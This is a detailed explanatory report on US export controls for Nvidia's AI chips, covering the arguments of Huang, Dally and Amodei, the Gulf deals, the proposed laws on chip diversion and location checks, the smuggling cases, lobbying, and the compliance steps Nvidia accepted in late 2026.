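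A new competitor in Asia or Europe would not automatically escape US export controls. Only a few companies, led by TSMC, can manufacture the most advanced chips. They need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and high-bandwidth memory that comes mostly from South Korea. The US controls apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept the worldwide scope of that provision in November. Dally can fairly say that no single nation controls this supply chain, because the United States needs Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to cooperate. Together, though, these countries can deny China much of what the chain produces.

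China therefore depends on what Huawei and other domestic companies can produce. Huawei's site in Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites does not measure each country's total capacity, and Chinese companies could spread their chips over more sites. Still, a shortage of chips explains a gap this large much better than a preference for smaller sites does.

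DeepSeek's experience is better evidence for Dally. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, so a leading Chinese developer is serving customers on Chinese hardware. "Substantial" is vague, though, and the claim is about running a model, which demands less of the hardware than training one.

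Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, also distinguished between inference and training in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). He said domestic processors could already do many inference tasks. Training requires thousands or tens of thousands of chips to work together reliably for months, and companies that change hardware have to adapt their software and keep data moving efficiently. Chen thought existing H20s and H200s could support Chinese companies' current operations for another six to twelve months, but that companies would have difficulty when they needed bigger clusters for their next flagship models. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with good reason to play up domestic chips, so Chen's admission of this difficulty is more credible than the article's headline.

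Some buyers have looked for ways to get Nvidia's chips anyway. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believes people are smuggling computers containing them (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). People would be unlikely to take that risk if they could easily buy an equally good machine from Huawei.

Dally's prediction about software is starting to come true inside China. DeepSeek has released code that makes it easier for others to run models on Ascend chips, and Chen expects Nvidia's advantage from CUDA to weaken as customers get their models working on other hardware. There is little sign yet of leadership leaving the United States. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October 2026 while China bought very little. But three years may be too short a test, and a company that can sell nearly everything it makes will not be hurt by losing a market until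 supply catches up with demand.

### The "American AI stack" and the Gulf

Huang wants other countries to build on the "American AI stack", meaning American chips together with the software, cloud services and models that run on them. The first principle Huang (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, is that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". His reasoning is the same as in Dally's warning about software. Developers write for the hardware they have, so a country will tend to stay with the supplier it starts with, whether that is Nvidia or Huawei.

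Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a related argument to foreign governments under the name "sovereign AI". At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he told them that every country should produce its own intelligence from its own data, because that data contains its language, culture and history. The argument also promotes Nvidia's products, since each country that follows the advice needs a data centre full of GPUs.

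In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, Nvidia announced a partnership with Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Humain planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000. The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the first large part, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate with Nvidia's chips. Supporters of the deals argued that if America refused to sell the chips, the Gulf states would buy from Huawei instead.

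The Gulf buyers needed American export licences and waited for them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If Huawei could have supplied comparable chips in those numbers, two very rich states would probably not have put up with the delay. The arrangement looks a lot like the one Smith sketched in 2023, in which chips go to approved operators under conditions. It also limits how sovereign the Gulf states' AI can be, because its owners need Washington's permission to expand.

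Huang's principles imply some control over supply. He told the committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. A government can arrange that only if the chips are scarce and it can direct the companies that sell them.

### Amodei's case against selling to China

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the United States has a chokepoint and should use it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he predicted that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. If China could get that many chips, he wrote, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might gain a lead that could last. DeepSeek's efficient models did not change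 his view, because he expected companies to spend the savings from cheaper training on building better models, which would leave whoever has more chips with an advantage.

Amodei also argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the most important period in AI development will probably fall within those years. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Huawei will eventually catch up. He dismissed the argument about spreading America's technology stack by comparing it to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. His position had not softened by July 2026, when he wrote that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", as EconoTimes reported.

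Amodei's forecast is the weak part of his case. If the decisive period comes later than he expects, or never comes, the controls will have given Huawei a reason to improve and achieved little. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in denying them chips, just as Nvidia has one in selling to them.

Huang replies that China already has AI and will keep developing it, so the choice is whether it uses American or Chinese hardware. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In remarks prepared for House investigators on 1 December, he said controls could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build its scale and standards. He compared this to 5G, the mobile-network technology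 in which Huawei became a world leader.

In a CNN interview in July 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the fear that China's military would use Nvidia's chips by saying it would avoid them because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. That may be true of some weapons programmes, but it is hard to reconcile with Dally's claim that no one controls a chokepoint, because a buyer has to worry about a cutoff only if the chips are hard to replace.

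The 5G comparison is a serious argument about the long run. Huawei sold network equipment around the world, often at lower prices, and many countries are still paying to remove it. To repeat that with AI chips, Huawei would first have to meet China's demand and still have many chips left to export, which Epoch's estimate suggests is some way off. Looser American export controls also would not guarantee Nvidia the Chinese market. Washington licensed the H200 for export, but Beijing protected Huawei by holding up imports.

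## Which checks on its chip sales has Nvidia opposed or accepted?

Dally told Senator Blackburn in 2023 that Nvidia had to be "very careful about who we sell our technology to", which leaves the choice of customers to Nvidia. For most of the next three years, the company fought proposals to let the government check or limit those choices, and Huang said there was no evidence that legally sold chips were being diverted to buyers or countries not allowed to have them. In late 2026, with Congress investigating, Nvidia accepted some outside checks and Huang admitted that people were smuggling its chips.

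### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office in January 2025. The rule would have let the United States and 18 close allies keep buying advanced chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Most other countries would have had a quota through 2027, normally 790 million points of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H200s, though approved data-centre operators could have bought more.

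Ned Finkle, then Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" in a company blog post. He objected that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs. He also thought it would weaken American companies abroad without making the country safer.

The rule's supporters were worried about chips reaching China through third countries. Anthropic asked the government to keep and tighten the rule, and mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in a fake baby bump and packed GPUs with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". Chinese customs officers had reported both methods, but Nvidia was partly right, since an AI server can weigh well over 100 kilograms, too much for a person to carry hidden under clothing. The later American cases involved large shipments through intermediaries.

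The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, as Nvidia had wanted, and never enforced it. The regulations stayed on the books until November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks sponsored with Democrat Elizabeth Warren, was narrower. A company would have had to certify, before selling an advanced chip to China or another country under an arms embargo, that American customers had the chance to buy the chip first and that the company had no backlog of American orders.

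Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve others. In the same campaign, it called the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a quota on hardware, "doomer science fiction". Dally had earlier used "science fiction" to describe machines that escape human control.

Supporters of the bill could point to Nvidia's November 2025 results, when Huang said that cloud GPUs were sold out. They could argue that if chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one that an American company cannot have. Nvidia answered that the older chips it might sell to China were not in short supply. Microsoft backed the bill, but as a very large American buyer it stood to gain from being served first.

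The Senate put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final version left it out. Supporters were still trying to get it into the bill a year later. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said the next defence bill should include export-control legislation from senators Banks, Dave McCormick and Pete Ricketts, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026).

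### Location checks and shut-off switches

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, and sellers would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had ended up in the wrong place. It apparently had not become law by early December 2026.

The usual way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Someone hiding a chip can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The chip also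 signs its reply with a secret key, so that another computer nearer the server cannot answer for it.

Real connections are slower than the theoretical limit, so the method is better at ruling out places than at finding a chip's exact position. It also requires the chip to be online, so smugglers could disconnect it, although a chip that stops responding would give inspectors a reason to visit.

Nvidia objected most strongly to a proposal from Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied in a blog post that backdoors and "kill switches" would give hackers a single point to attack. He compared a remote shut-off to a car dealer keeping control of the customer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American scheme to give the government access to encrypted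 calls, in which researchers found serious flaws.

That is a good argument against a switch that can disable a hospital's computers, but a much weaker one against a timed reply, which gives nobody the power to turn anything off. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to treat the two together. Chinese officials had questioned it about backdoors days before Reber's post, and any American tracking feature would make its chips harder to sell in China.

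Four months later Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software. Customers could choose whether to install it, according to Reuters reporting in The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The program would monitor a chip's performance and use the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers to estimate the chip's location, about as accurately as other internet services can. Nvidia planned to publish the code so that outside researchers could examine it. The data would flow only from the chip to Nvidia, and the company repeated that "there is no kill switch".

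The software would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better security features for proving their identity. Nvidia was still looking at options for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s and H200s in a big smuggling case that prosecutors announced that same week.

### Lobbying and access to Trump

American companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 in 2024 and several times as much in 2025, during the fights over all these measures. The filings list topics and sums, but not what lobbyists said or whether it changed anyone's mind.

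Huang often made Nvidia's case himself. On 3 December 2025, while Congress was settling the defence bill, he met Trump and then met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). He told reporters that the GAIN AI Act would be even worse for the country than the AI Diffusion Rule. Within days, Congress had left the Act out of the defence bill and Trump had approved H200 sales to China.

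Warren said at the 2026 hearing that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions, and he won." His lobbying is well documented, but it may not have decided the outcome, because White House officials had their own objections to the bill.

Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, a couple of months before the administration allowed the H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Warren called the affair a "huge corruption scandal". The timing justifies her questions, but no one has produced evidence that the administration allowed the sales in return for the donation. There is also some evidence against such exchanges, since the government restricted the H20 within days of Huang attending a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago in April 2025.

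Trump's own account of the H20 deal that August is better evidence of influence. He said he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales and that Huang had talked him down to 15%.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declined to appear at the Senate Banking Committee's AI hearing on 11 June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify*, 2026). He later had a private dinner with Republican senators, which Warren criticised (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*). The hearing went ahead with other witnesses, including David Feith, a former National Security Council official, who argued for export controls to preserve American advantages in technology, the economy and security (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban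 Affairs*).

Trump also influenced Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation. Mollman and Feldman reported that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. The board reinstated Huang after 11 days, which Trump says he pushed for.

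### What Huang said about diversion

Most of the dates below come from a letter from Warren to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The entries on Megaspeed and Huang's admission come from NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore charges three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips |
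| 17 May 2025 | Bloomberg reports Huang's statement that he sees no evidence of AI chip diversion |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list |
| 20 November 2025 | Huang again denies diversion. The US Justice Department announces arrests over exports of Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand |
| 8 December 2025 | The Justice Department announces that it has shut down a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, $160 million of H100s and H200s |
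| 19 March 2026 | Prosecutors announce charges against three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over about $510 million of servers |
| 1 June 2026 | Warren asks Nvidia what records its audit committee has seen to support the "no evidence" claims |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang tells senators: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" |

A Texas businessman had already pleaded guilty in the $160 million case when prosecutors made it public. From then on, at the latest, it was unreasonable to describe smuggling as a rumour. The Supermicro indictment is an allegation, and it names individuals, not the company.

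Huang's denial of November 2025 is the hardest to defend. Five months earlier, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because of what happened during inspections of the company's data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of the boxes there. The unopened boxes are evidence, though not proof, that someone sent chips to China, and Nvidia apparently took them seriously enough to give up a large customer.

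When Warren accused him of lying, Huang replied that it "was not a lie", because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. His written testimony extended this defence to the whole company, saying he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer that it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. This careful wording covers only belief, whereas US export rules also count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Warren's letter quotes government guidance that a seller who goes ahead despite unexplained "red flags" risks being treated as having known.

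It therefore matters when the doubts began, and news reports give different years. NPR reported that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. An AFP report in The Straits Times said he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting them. He may have been answering two slightly different questions, but learning of the investigation would have alerted Nvidia to the possibility. Megaspeed stayed off the no-sell list until June 2025.

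None of this is a finding against Nvidia. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Warren alleged that some of Megaspeed's chips were in a Shanghai data-centre project, and Huang said Nvidia was still investigating firms connected with it.

There is no reliable public figure for how many chips have reached China. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall and so has an incentive to overestimate, alleged in May 2026 that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. That estimate combines illegal diversion with sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, and some of those sales may have been lawful. Two weeks before the allegation, Huang had said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped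 to zero".

His explanation of how chips leak is plausible. Nvidia sells to computer makers, which put the chips into servers and sell those to data centres or cloud companies, so the end users are often not Nvidia's customers. But that is also the best argument for checks further down the supply chain, which Nvidia had spent much of 2025 resisting.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network from another country, requires exporters and data-centre operators to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. An operator also needs a licence if it bought chips for a permitted use and later starts renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to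 show people on shopping sites and social media.

Morrison Foerster pointed out that operators cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting the work among several linked sites. The firm also thought some of the rule's claims about whether earlier remote-access deals were legal could be challenged. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Warren had accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports and reportedly muzzling investigators. Howard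 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due to answer the committee's questions on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come.

The rule brings back part of what Nvidia had fought in the AI Diffusion Rule. It adds Singapore and four other countries to the licensing system, all of which would have had quotas under the earlier rule, but it sets no national quotas.

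### What Nvidia accepted

On 17 November, while Huang was out, Nvidia's board set up a committee of three directors to oversee national security and export compliance. Nvidia said the committee would meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. A second set of measures followed on 30 November, after Huang had returned and the day before House investigators questioned him. They include a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. The company was still considering candidates.

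In the most concrete change, Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that grew out of the optional software of 2025. It will let them verify their chips' identity and location for government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a few per cent of Nvidia's recent output at most. Huang said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in about a year.

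Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, described the tool as verifying the identity and location of users. According to Nvidia's announcement, it identifies the products, not their users. It could confirm that a GPU is in Malaysia without revealing that a Chinese company is renting it. It also couldn't detect a server that a middleman diverts before anyone installs the software. It might have helped in the Megaspeed case, because chips still in their boxes would have been missing from the count, giving Nvidia a reason to open the boxes. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the tool, but he acknowledged in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

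Nvidia also said it would implement the new remote-access rule worldwide, but the rule already applies to data centres wherever they are. Its support for a law giving the remote-access rules explicit statutory authority matters more, because a future administration could withdraw the rule, while an act of Congress would be harder to undo. Nvidia named no bill, but the House had passed one for a similar purpose, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026.

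Nvidia also expressed "confidence in Congress" to decide, with the administration, which chips may go to countries of concern and how many. In saying so, the company accepted limits in principle but did not commit to any particular one. It did not endorse the Chip Security Act or a shut-off switch. Nvidia said it had "always supported first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries, which is close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act. But it did not endorse that bill, which would have made priority for American buyers a condition of selling to China.
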